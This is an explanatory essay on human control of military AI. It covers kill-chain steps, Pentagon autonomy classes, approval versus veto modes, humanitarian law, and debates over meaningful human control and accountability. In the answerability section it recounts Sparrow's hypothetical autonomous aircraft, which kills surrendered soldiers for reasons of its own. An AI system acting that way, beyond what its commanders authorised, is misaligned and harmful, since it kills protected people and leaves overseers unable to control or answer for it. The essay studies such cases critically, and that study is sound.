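# Human control in military and government AI: designing systems so that a person can intervene to protect life

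## Where does a person stand in a military AI system?

Human control of military and government AI means the arrangements through which people direct, check and stop software that helps to use force or decide cases about individuals. These include technical features, such as a screen that shows what the software has found or a switch that calls off an attack, as well as orders, training and law. Most armed forces and public authorities that use such software say that a human stays in control, but the phrase covers very different degrees of control. A pilot who steers a drone all the way to its target is in control, but a supervisor who has a few seconds to press stop also officially counts as being in control. The operator runs or supervises a system while it is working, and the commander authorises its use, often earlier and from somewhere else.

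The war in Sudan gives an idea of the harm armed drones now do to civilians. On 17 November 2026 the UN Human Rights Office reported that the conflict had killed at least 1,390 civilians between January and June, and that drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of these deaths. The press release, which appears as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), uses the word "casualties" for the deaths, as do some press accounts, including one in Mother Jones, although the word normally includes the wounded. *الأمم المتحدة*, a report in the Egyptian daily Shorouk News, puts the number killed by drones at 1,120 or more, which is 81 per cent of 1,390. By the end of October the UN office had confirmed more than 2,230 civilian deaths over ten months, with drones causing over 1,630 of them, or about 73 per cent. The office expects the true toll to be higher.

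These numbers are evidence about drones but provide very little evidence about autonomy. Mother Jones adds that semi-autonomous drones carried out some of the strikes, but the UN press release does not specify how much of the flying or aiming was done by software. It records at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities in six months, and it lists the targeting of civilians among the patterns of the war. A person with complete control of a drone can fly it into a market. System design can give a person the means to protect life but not the will to do so, and human control protects life only when the person has both.

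### One strike, step by step

Soldiers call the sequence of an attack the "kill chain", divided here into six steps: find, identify, track, decide, engage and assess. In the war in Ukraine, pilots steer small first-person-view drones through these attacks by live video from the drone's nose. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the rest of the crew. For each drone, someone else watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to attack. It takes three to six people for one drone to hit one target.

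Before any of them can act, a person or a machine has to *find* a vehicle. Ukrainian units use Delta, battlefield software that merges video from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send in through a chatbot. The next step is to *identify* the vehicle, which might be an enemy tank, a friendly one or a tractor. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition, software that classifies what a sensor picks up, is already routine in Ukraine. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military also used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Then the crew must *track* the vehicle as it moves, though software on some drones can do this without help.

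To *decide* is the commander's part. In the crew that CSIS describes, a person still does it.

To *engage*, the drone flies at the vehicle and explodes. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the radio link on the way. Mother Jones reports that many drones in this war therefore hand the steering to software for the last 500 metres. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, worked similarly. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their own flight path after losing the signal. Last, someone has to *assess* what the strike hit and whether it hurt anyone else. This step gets less attention than the others. CSIS lists systematic analysis after missions among the things US forces still have to build around their AI.

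Software now works at the steps before and after the decision, and the person's role has shrunk towards the decision itself. That person depends heavily on the earlier steps. A commander who approves an attack on "a tank" may be relying on a label that software attached to a few dozen pixels. An intervention point is a time when a person can approve, change or stop what a system does next. The pilot of a first-person-view drone has one long intervention point, which lasts until the link fails or the software takes over. Other systems have one or two brief ones, or none after launch.

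### Five classes of system

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The definitions depend on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, but no revised text appears to be public, and the 2023 definitions remain the reference. The table places the directive's three classes of weapon between piloted drones and software that only advises.

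| Class | Who selects the target | What a person can do once it is running | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The crew | Steer or break off, while the link holds | First-person-view drones in Ukraine |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | Varies; after launch, sometimes nothing | Switchblade 600 |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | Halt an engagement | Altius 600 and 700, as marketed |
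| Autonomous weapon | The weapon | Nothing, unless the designers provided for it | Harpy |
| Decision-support system | People, from what the software proposes | Reject or change the proposal | Maven Smart System |

A semi-autonomous weapon can automate much of an attack. Under the directive, its software may search for potential targets, identify them, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and home in, provided that an operator still decides which targets to engage. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Just Security reports that in earlier versions a human did most of the piloting and gave up control only for the final dive, when the guidance system could pursue the selected target even without a link to the operator.

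The operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a case where the boundary is unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, but when the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The stricter reading, that they may not, seems better, because working out which tanks belonged to the original formation is a new selection that no person makes.

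An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It matches sensor data against a target profile, a description of what it may attack. Israel's Harpy drone, whose target profile is essentially a radar signal, has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s. The person who launches such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out. People object to this uncertainty, which exists with or without machine learning.

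Newer claims of full autonomy are harder to verify. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says in one passage that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Wreckage and video seldom show whether a person or the software chose the target, and nobody has publicly established that either weapon was fully autonomous.

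An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", in the directive's words. The use the Pentagon has most clearly in mind is defending a ship or a base against a mass of incoming missiles, and it exempts such systems from its special senior review if they attack only objects. Among drones, the nearest example is the Altius, which the American company Anduril has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort. By that account, the Altius could operate as an autonomous weapon, but its users run it as a semi-autonomous one. Its class therefore depends on a setting and an order, both of which can change faster than the hardware.

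Decision-support systems, such as the Maven Smart System, do not fire weapons themselves. Maven is US software for intelligence and targeting, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made a formal programme of record in March 2026. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and people usually think of the weapon as the drone rather than the software directing it. CSIS argues that software that merges the feeds, assigns the targets and directs the drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator, because otherwise the safeguards would not cover the software where the lethal choice is made. The argument is sound for software of that kind. When software only proposes targets, human control depends on what the people between the proposal and the strike actually do.

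### Approval mode and veto mode

A system in approval mode acts only if a person says yes, while one in veto mode acts unless a person says no in time. The two may produce identical results when the operator is alert and quick. But if the operator is distracted, swamped or cut off, the system in approval mode holds its fire and the one in veto mode strikes. Approval mode is therefore safer for people on the ground when an attack drone is over a town. On a ship with missiles seconds away, however, the crew may die if nobody approves the defensive fire in time.

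The usual term is "human in the loop" when a person must approve an action and "human on the loop" when a person can veto it. Just Security roughly matches these terms to semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, respectively. A fire-and-forget missile shows why the match is inexact. It counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, but after launch that person is out of the loop, and nobody may be able to call the missile back. Descriptions of the Altius also differ, with the marketing placing the person "on the loop" and the interview placing them "in the loop".

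The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the new text gives "human in the loop" another meaning. Bloomberg's account, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes the doctrine as using the term for systems "in which a human initiates actions". The doctrine also anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor. Software that proposes a strike to an officer who then clicks yes fits neither description well, since the machine began the action and the human permitted it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. An outsider could not check that assurance without knowing which decisions count as critical and what the human does at each.

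Approval and veto are narrower terms and easier to test, because a tester can leave the controls alone and see whether the system acts. Neither term covers whether the person understands enough to make a meaningful decision, which is the subject of the dispute over "meaningful human control".

### The law, and the people the design is for

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to all of these weapons. Three of its duties matter most here.

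- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at the combatants and the military objects.
- Proportionality: they must not attack where the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

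The duties apply at different steps of the strike. Distinction depends largely on identifying the target, and software already does much of that. Proportionality is judged when deciding whether to strike, and it requires information that a target profile does not contain, such as who is standing beside the vehicle and how much destroying it matters at that moment. Precautions continue until impact, because a bus can pull up after the commander has approved the strike. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons make these rules harder to follow because it is difficult to predict and limit what the weapons do.

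Human-centred design is an engineering tradition that starts from the people who will use a system. Designers study what users have to do, what they can see and how much time and attention they have, then build something, watch real users try it and fix what they struggle with. The directive's rules for the operator's interface take a similar approach. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules serve the operator, but a weapon's designers also have to consider the people it may harm, who never see the screen and can't be invited to a trial. The directive addresses them separately, through its requirement to minimise "unintended engagements", a term that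 includes unacceptable harm to bystanders. Designing for them as well means asking whether each thing on the operator's screen would help someone notice, in time to stop, that the vehicle in the frame is an ambulance.

### The example drone

The armed drone in this example is invented, because fixed numbers make timing and distance easier to follow, and real drones vary too much and their details are too secret to provide them. It flies at 28 metres a second, about 100 km/h. Its commander has authorised it to attack only armoured vehicles, inside a square 5 km on each side, for 30 minutes.

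At that speed it crosses the square in about three minutes and can fly about 50 km before its time runs out, so it could pass over the same road many times, with different traffic each time. If the operator hesitates for ten seconds, it flies another 280 metres. If software took over for the last 500 metres, as it does on many drones in Ukraine, it would steer for about 18 seconds.

"Armoured vehicles" is a general class of target, not a specific target group, so the commander's authorisation has not selected a target in the directive's sense. Someone or something still has to pick the vehicle, and the same drone hardware can fall into three categories depending on the operator's role. It is a semi-autonomous weapon if it waits for an operator to approve each vehicle, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if it attacks unless the operator stops it, and an unsupervised autonomous weapon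 if the operator cannot stop it.

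## What does it mean for such a system to respect human life and values?

Governments, soldiers and campaigners all want military AI to respect human life, but they mean different things by it. Some want lawful outcomes and fewer civilian deaths, whoever or whatever makes the decisions. Some want human agency, meaning that only a person may decide to kill a person. Others want answerability, so that somebody has to account for each death. Campaigners tend to press for all three. The joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots mentions unlawful killings, the erosion of accountability and the undermining of human dignity. But these demands can conflict. A machine might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, yet leave nobody to blame for the deaths it caused. A soldier who shoots a prisoner meets the demands for human agency and answerability,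 because a person made the decision and a court can try him for it, but the killing is still unlawful.

### Lawful outcomes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded, made the best-known case for judging these weapons by results. His 2010 paper, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, starts from how badly soldiers can behave, drawing on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, which meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent overall would have treated every noncombatant as an insurgent. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat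 people as those with low levels.

A robot has no anger and doesn't need to protect itself. Arkin therefore expects it could hold its fire when a target is uncertain, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. It could carry sensors that see better than human eyes and combine reports from many sources before firing. It would also be free of "scenario fulfilment", people's habit, under stress, of fitting new information to what they already expect. That habit may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their violations.

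In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin wrote that machines could come to obey the law better than soldiers, but "not soon and not easily", and in narrow situations in wars between states rather than in counterinsurgency. His own prototype had run only in simulation. Its central part, the "ethical governor", was software that checked each proposed use of force against rules drawn from the law of war and blocked any that broke them. Arkin supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could meet international standards. But he thought that if they ever outperformed soldiers, there might be a moral duty to use them, much as Human Rights Watch had urged armies to use precision bombs in cities.

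The survey supports only half of the comparison. It shows that people often behave badly, but nobody had measured how a robot would behave in the same streets, and much of the misconduct it counts, such as kicking someone, is nothing an armed drone could do. How often soldiers fire at the wrong person is a separate measure that matters more here. Complying with the law consists mostly of telling combatants from civilians, recognising people who are out of the fight and translating the law into a form that a machine can apply, and Arkin himself lists all three among the problems still to solve.

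Any unmanned weapon has part of this advantage, whether or not it is autonomous. The operator of a remotely piloted drone is in no danger from the man on the screen and can wait for a better look. To justify autonomy, a machine would have to do better than that operator, not just better than a terrified infantryman. The operator does have other weaknesses, and Arkin cites work on how distance numbs people to killing. A machine without emotions also doesn't help when the killing is deliberate. Arkin's list of reasons people kill civilians in war includes genocide, punishment and strategy. Leaders often make those choices, and a robot would carry out their orders unless its designers had given it the ability to refuse. Arkin acknowledges the objection that armed forces may be reluctant to allow that.

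Lawyers disagree about how much judgement the weapon itself must have. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty of distinction governs how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. Between regular armies, distinction largely means recognising objects such as tanks. Releasing an autonomous anti-tank weapon can be lawful even if it may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, depending on how many bulldozers are likely to be nearby, whether a more discriminate weapon is available and how much destroying the tanks matters. This seems a fair reading of the law, and it puts the burden on the commander who chooses the place and time. It helps less where fighters wear no uniform. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, gave the example of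 a civilian holding a large piece of metal, whom a robot would have to distinguish from a fighter in plain clothes.

Proportionality is harder still, because recognition alone is not enough to judge it. Written as a threshold, the rule would forbid an attack when H/A > k, where H is the expected civilian harm and A is the military advantage. Software can estimate H, at least roughly, from the size of the blast and the people in view. But A has no unit and changes during the battle, and no treaty gives a value for k. Heyns points out that lawyers explain the rule through ideas such as common sense, good faith and the "reasonable military commander". Nobody has specified these ideas for a machine, and it is unclear whether a rule with a fixed k would still be the proportionality rule.

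Some of the experts Heyns cites would have the commander weigh civilian harm against military advantage and leave the machine to recognise targets. This works as long as the facts the commander weighed stay true. The example drone's commander might judge before launch that the road is empty and that each vehicle destroyed will slow an attack on a town. Twenty-five minutes later, families may be fleeing along the same road and the attack may be over, but an armoured vehicle will still match the target profile. So the drone needs tight limits on where and how long it can operate, or an operator who can call it off.

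On this view, civilians come first. Enemy soldiers count once they are wounded, captured or surrendering, but those still fighting are lawful targets, and their deaths don't count against the weapon. One's own troops benefit because robots take risks in their place. Heyns warned that a state that risks no soldiers may fight more readily, so that total deaths rise even if each conflict kills fewer people. If a weapon halved the civilian deaths per strike but its low cost tripled the number of strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Measuring errors per strike on a test range would not predict this increase, because it depends on how many strikes a government orders.

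### Human agency

Heyns asks whether it would be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. He treats this as the overriding question because, if the answer is yes, no level of technical skill can make up for it. He believes that machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, should not have power of life and death over people, including enemy fighters. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds a similar view. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told NPR in November 2026 that better technology could not fix the problem, which she called "a moral red line" (KIOS, *Killer robots*).

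If the law allows the other side to shoot a soldier, it is not obvious why killing that soldier because of a sensor match would wrong them. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose argument Heyns reports, holds that IHL implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, and that every death without one is arbitrary. This is doubtful in the ordinary sense of "arbitrary". A drone that strikes a tank because it is a tank follows a rule, and does so for a reason that most soldiers would accept. Asaro needs the stronger claim that a person must have considered the killing and found it justified. Heyns offers some support. He thinks that someone must take on the burden of each life lost, and he traces the founding of the United Nations to leaders who had personally made the decisions of two world wars. This is again partly an argument about consequences, and it is hard to check.

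His more specific point, about mercy, is that soldiers can do better than the law requires, whereas designers would build a machine to meet the legal minimum and it would never do more. Common Dreams (2013) quotes him as saying that humans can know when a situation calls for leniency, such as when a soldier surrenders. Arkin's survey shows that soldiers also fall below the minimum, so a law-abiding machine would remove some of the worst conduct as well as some of the best. One indication of how much mercy might be lost is a Second World War study, cited by Arkin, in which only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have disputed the figure, but if it is even roughly right, soldiers' reluctance to kill has spared many people whom no law protected.

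Critics answer that war has long killed people without anyone attending to them as individuals. Artillery crews seldom see whom they hit, and a mine goes off under whoever steps on it. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow based an ethical objection to autonomous weapons on respect for enemy combatants. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), says that his case depends on an illusory difference between these weapons and accepted ones.

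Defenders can concede the point about mines. Heyns counts the absence of a human decision among the reasons why states banned landmines. For artillery, they can say that an officer decided to fire at that place, at that moment and for a reason, even without knowing who was there. This is a good answer, but it means that if artillery is acceptable, respect can't require anyone to consider the particular person who dies. It can only require someone to decide that force is justified here and now, and how closely a decision is tied to a time and place is a matter of degree. A shell lands within a minute or two, near the point the crew aimed at, whereas the example drone may strike anywhere in 25 square kilometres at any time in half an hour. A drone confined to one stretch of road for two minutes would be closer to the shell than to a minefield. On this reasoning, Hinds's red line looks more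 like a difference of degree, though a treaty may still need to draw a line somewhere.

The ICRC distinguishes between autonomous weapons that target people and those that target objects such as tanks and radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language based on this distinction and justifies it mainly by the risk of error. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. Dignity alone does not explain the distinction, since the crew inside a tank also dies from a sensor match.

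The view gives enemy combatants more protection than the law does, because it protects them even while they are lawful targets. That protection may put others at risk. Sailors may die while a person decides whether to shoot down incoming missiles, though shooting down a missile kills nobody, and many defenders of human agency would let a machine do it. A harder case is a machine that would kill half as many civilians as soldiers would. Heyns's position implies keeping the soldiers, and someone would have to justify that to the families of the additional dead. No one has shown that such a machine exists, so the choice is still hypothetical. But anyone who would choose the machine in that case thinks that human agency matters a lot, not that it is overriding, and this weaker view is easier to defend.

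This view also requires a human decision to be more than a formality. According to Heyns, a supervisor's power to override means little when the machine decides in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot practically access. He considers the supervisor of such a weapon to be out of the loop.

### Answerability

Sparrow's earlier and better-known objection is about blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no mistake about them. It has full knowledge of the situation and kills them for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that in this case nobody fairly could:

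1. A side fights justly only if someone can bear responsibility for the people it kills. This is the least that it owes an enemy, and without it, he writes, it treats the enemy like vermin.
2. The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. And a system that learns from experience may do things that they could neither predict nor control.
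3. The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon, as an artillery officer does by firing. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less those choices are the commander's, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish him for them.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it. Punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.
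5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. He expects military machines to enter the same middle ground and stay there for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its fame suggests. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray. Arkin uses "autonomy" in the roboticist's sense, which does not imply free will, and concludes that a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper in the same journal as Sparrow's, argues that his argument rests on an incoherent assumption and that these weapons are not wrong in principle. A drone that mistakes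 a bulldozer for a tank has certainly not chosen anything in Sparrow's sense. But a gap in responsibility can open even when the machine has no will of its own, because we usually blame people for what they knew or should have known. A commander may not know how software that an engineer retrained last month will behave in snow, and the programmer may understand the software but know nothing about the snow, so each has an excuse.

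Many lawyers reply that the commander remains accountable for whatever he uses, as Hinds told NPR. Heller (2023) separates direct responsibility from command responsibility. Command responsibility covers a superior who knew or should have known that a subordinate was going to commit a crime, and who failed to prevent or punish it. Heyns doubts that commanders will understand a robot's programming well enough for this to work, and a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Direct responsibility fits better, because an officer who sends a weapon into a town, knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, is guilty through his own order. But it does not cover an officer who relied in good faith on a weapon that other people had tested and approved.

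Under the "Rendulic Rule", which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, commanders answer only for what they could reasonably have known at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* relies on it to argue that a pilot attacking a trench need not notice a wounded man whom an infantryman in that trench would have to spare. If courts applied the rule this way to autonomous weapons, commanders whose systems showed them less would have less to answer for. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target could counter this, but only if fitting a better camera or keeping an operator connected counts as feasible.

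Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for what its armed forces do and can owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime. Heyns suggests relying on this more, assigning responsibility to someone before each use, and recording lethal operations so that others can review the footage. These measures would probably close most of the legal gap. They only partly answer Sparrow's objection, because he wants a person who took responsibility for the decision to kill and could explain it to the relatives. Assigning responsibility in advance does identify someone, but, as Sparrow warned, officers may then be punished for things they did not control.

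Operators run the same risk. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, who often had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first detailed case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly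 to human error. The operators had made errors, but the designers had given them a misleading control room, and the managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged and set off the accident.

The operator of a supervised weapon can easily end up in the same position, with a stop button that makes them responsible for an attack they had no real chance to judge. Sparrow saw a similar problem in advisory software. If a display wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile and the pilot fires, the pilot made the decision by relying on a display that other people built. The gap and the crumple zone can occur in the same incident, when those who could have prevented a failure escape blame and someone who couldn't is punished. To prevent this, some philosophers want designers to meet a "tracing condition", which requires that a system's actions lead back to a person who understood what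 it could do.

Answerability applies to every death, so enemy soldiers and their families have the same claim to an explanation as civilians do. It also protects people on one's own side from unfair punishment.

### A soldier raises his hands

The example drone, in veto mode, is diving at an armoured vehicle when the hatch opens. A crewman climbs out and raises his hands. The drone is 200 metres away and will reach him in about seven seconds.

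A soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and who neither fights on nor tries to escape, is no longer a lawful target. This also applies to anyone the attacker should have recognised as surrendering. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, gave two reasons why recognising surrender would be difficult for machines: they have to perceive what people are doing as well as who they are, often through smoke or in bad light, and interpret signals whose meaning depends on the circumstances. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that soldiers are responsible for making their surrender clear, that attackers need not read minds, and that machines can already recognise someone laying down weapons and raising his hands.

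Computer vision has improved so much since 2015 that Sparrow's point about perception is now much weaker, though his point about context has weakened less. The crewman may have a rifle slung on his back, or only one hand free because he is holding up a wounded friend, and he may not have seen the drone at all. A claim that machines recognise surrender reliably would need error rates for scenes like these as well as for a man standing in the open with both arms up. There is also nobody there to take him prisoner. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, from DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance, divides surrender into the attempt, its processing and its completion. A drone that destroys itself in the attack can only spare him by turning away.

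The table gives three ways in which the seven seconds might end.

| What happens | Lawful outcomes | Human agency | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software recognises the raised hands and breaks off | Met | Not met: no person decided to spare him | No death to answer for |
| The software misses an unclear surrender and strikes | Possibly met, if the signal was too unclear to protect him | Not met, unless the operator had a real chance to judge | Depends on who knew how often the software misses such signals |
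| The operator understands the gesture and lets the drone strike | Not met | Met in form: a person decided | Met: a court can try the operator |

The crewman would presumably want the software to break off, which is a problem for anyone who values human agency above everything else. Defenders of that view can say that it was wrong to leave his life to a program at all, but it seems strange to say he was wronged if he survives as a result. Heyns argued that people can show mercy, but some won't, so the operator who lets the drone strike is a problem for anyone who thinks that a human decision guarantees respect.

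The unclear surrender is likely to cause the most trouble in practice, because it will look obvious to an inquiry that can pause the drone's video on the frame where the hands are highest. The operator had seven seconds, a small moving picture and perhaps other drones to watch. Heyns wanted recordings to make responsibility easier to establish. To be fair to the operator, the recordings would have to show what was on the operator's screen and for how long, and whether a stop command could still have reached the drone in time.

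## What makes human control meaningful?

Meaningful human control is the demand that human control over the use of force be real and not nominal. The phrase began as a response to a minister, Lord Astor of Hever, who told the House of Lords on behalf of the British Ministry of Defence in March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, the British campaign group Article 36 (2013) replied in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that this promise excluded very little. It pointed out that somebody always sets the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a government could keep the promise with a drone that chose its own targets. The ministry had already considered such an aircraft in a 2011 doctrine note. Its staff wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from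 its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal.

Article 36, which takes its name from a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, wanted Britain to commit itself to meaningful human control over each individual attack. It gave three minimum requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the purpose of the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason why anything in particular has become a target.
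- Action: a person does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

One attack may cover several objects, but on this account control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need someone to consider the target and its surroundings at the time. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) said that, at a minimum, control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

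The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of researchers that overlaps with Article 36, asked for more in May 2014. It called for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Campaigners also used the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what states should ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without such control. Under that description, the weapons a ban would cover depend on how the phrase is defined.

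### Accounts drawn from practice

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre, two analysts at a Washington think tank, start from weapons that soldiers already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then steers the missile. They still count the pilot as in control, because he combines what the sensors show with what he knows about the weapon and the situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful. They contrast him with a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, that person has almost no control over its use, even though a human fired it.

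From such comparisons they derive three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers build and test the weapon, and instructors train its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre do not think meaningful human control requires being able to call a weapon back. They reject the stricter 2014 standard because it would rule out weapons as old as the sling, whose users could not recall a stone or have full awareness of where it would land. In their view, a trained operator who understands how a fire-and-forget missile behaves can control it by choosing when to launch it.

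Horowitz and Scharre base their definition of meaningful human control on what armed forces already do. If every weapon now in uncontroversial use has to meet the definition, it can never be used to show that one of those weapons gives people too little control. The definition also suits a missile that flies for a minute better than a drone that waits for half an hour. Its second component requires the operator to have sufficient information but doesn't specify when, and information that was sufficient at launch gets older while the drone waits. Horowitz and Scharre also don't settle whether meaningful human control is a way of complying with existing law or a new legal principle. If it is a new principle, a weapon that met every other rule of war could still be illegal for lack of it.

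*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, puts more weight on things that an outsider can inspect. Its aim was to identify practical elements of control. SIPRI describes the problem this way: the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, and the user does not know or choose the specific target. The ICRC lists three types of measure to reduce this unpredictability or compensate for it: controls on the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target it may attack; controls on the environment where people use it; and human supervision. For the example drone, these could mean attacking only armoured vehicles, flying only where there are no civilians, and having an operator who can stop it.

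These measures can partly substitute for one another. For example, weak supervision does less harm over an empty stretch of sea than over a town. A designer can therefore use the study to strengthen one type of control where another is impossible, but cannot tell from a list of measures alone how much of each is enough.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, asked what kind of control people need if they are to be responsible for what a machine does. They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who knows he should go out and help someone in the street, but cannot make himself do it, fails the first requirement.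 A victim of brainwashing fails the second, because the reasons that move him are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" beyond one person's head to include the machine and everyone who designs, deploys and operates it, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition is that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's analysis of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target. A method for finding out whether P is true tracks P if:

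- were P false, the method would not report P; and
- were P true, the method would report P.

Both conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record on past cases can't establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. Similarly, a drone that had learned to recognise tanks by churned mud might do well in trials and then attack a tractor that had churned up a field.

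No sensor is perfect, and the two philosophers accept that people will have to decide how reliable is reliable enough. In practice, the two conditions then become measures of how often the system reports children who are not there and how often it misses children who are. For a weapon, misses matter far more because they may kill children, while a false report only causes an attack to be called off unnecessarily.

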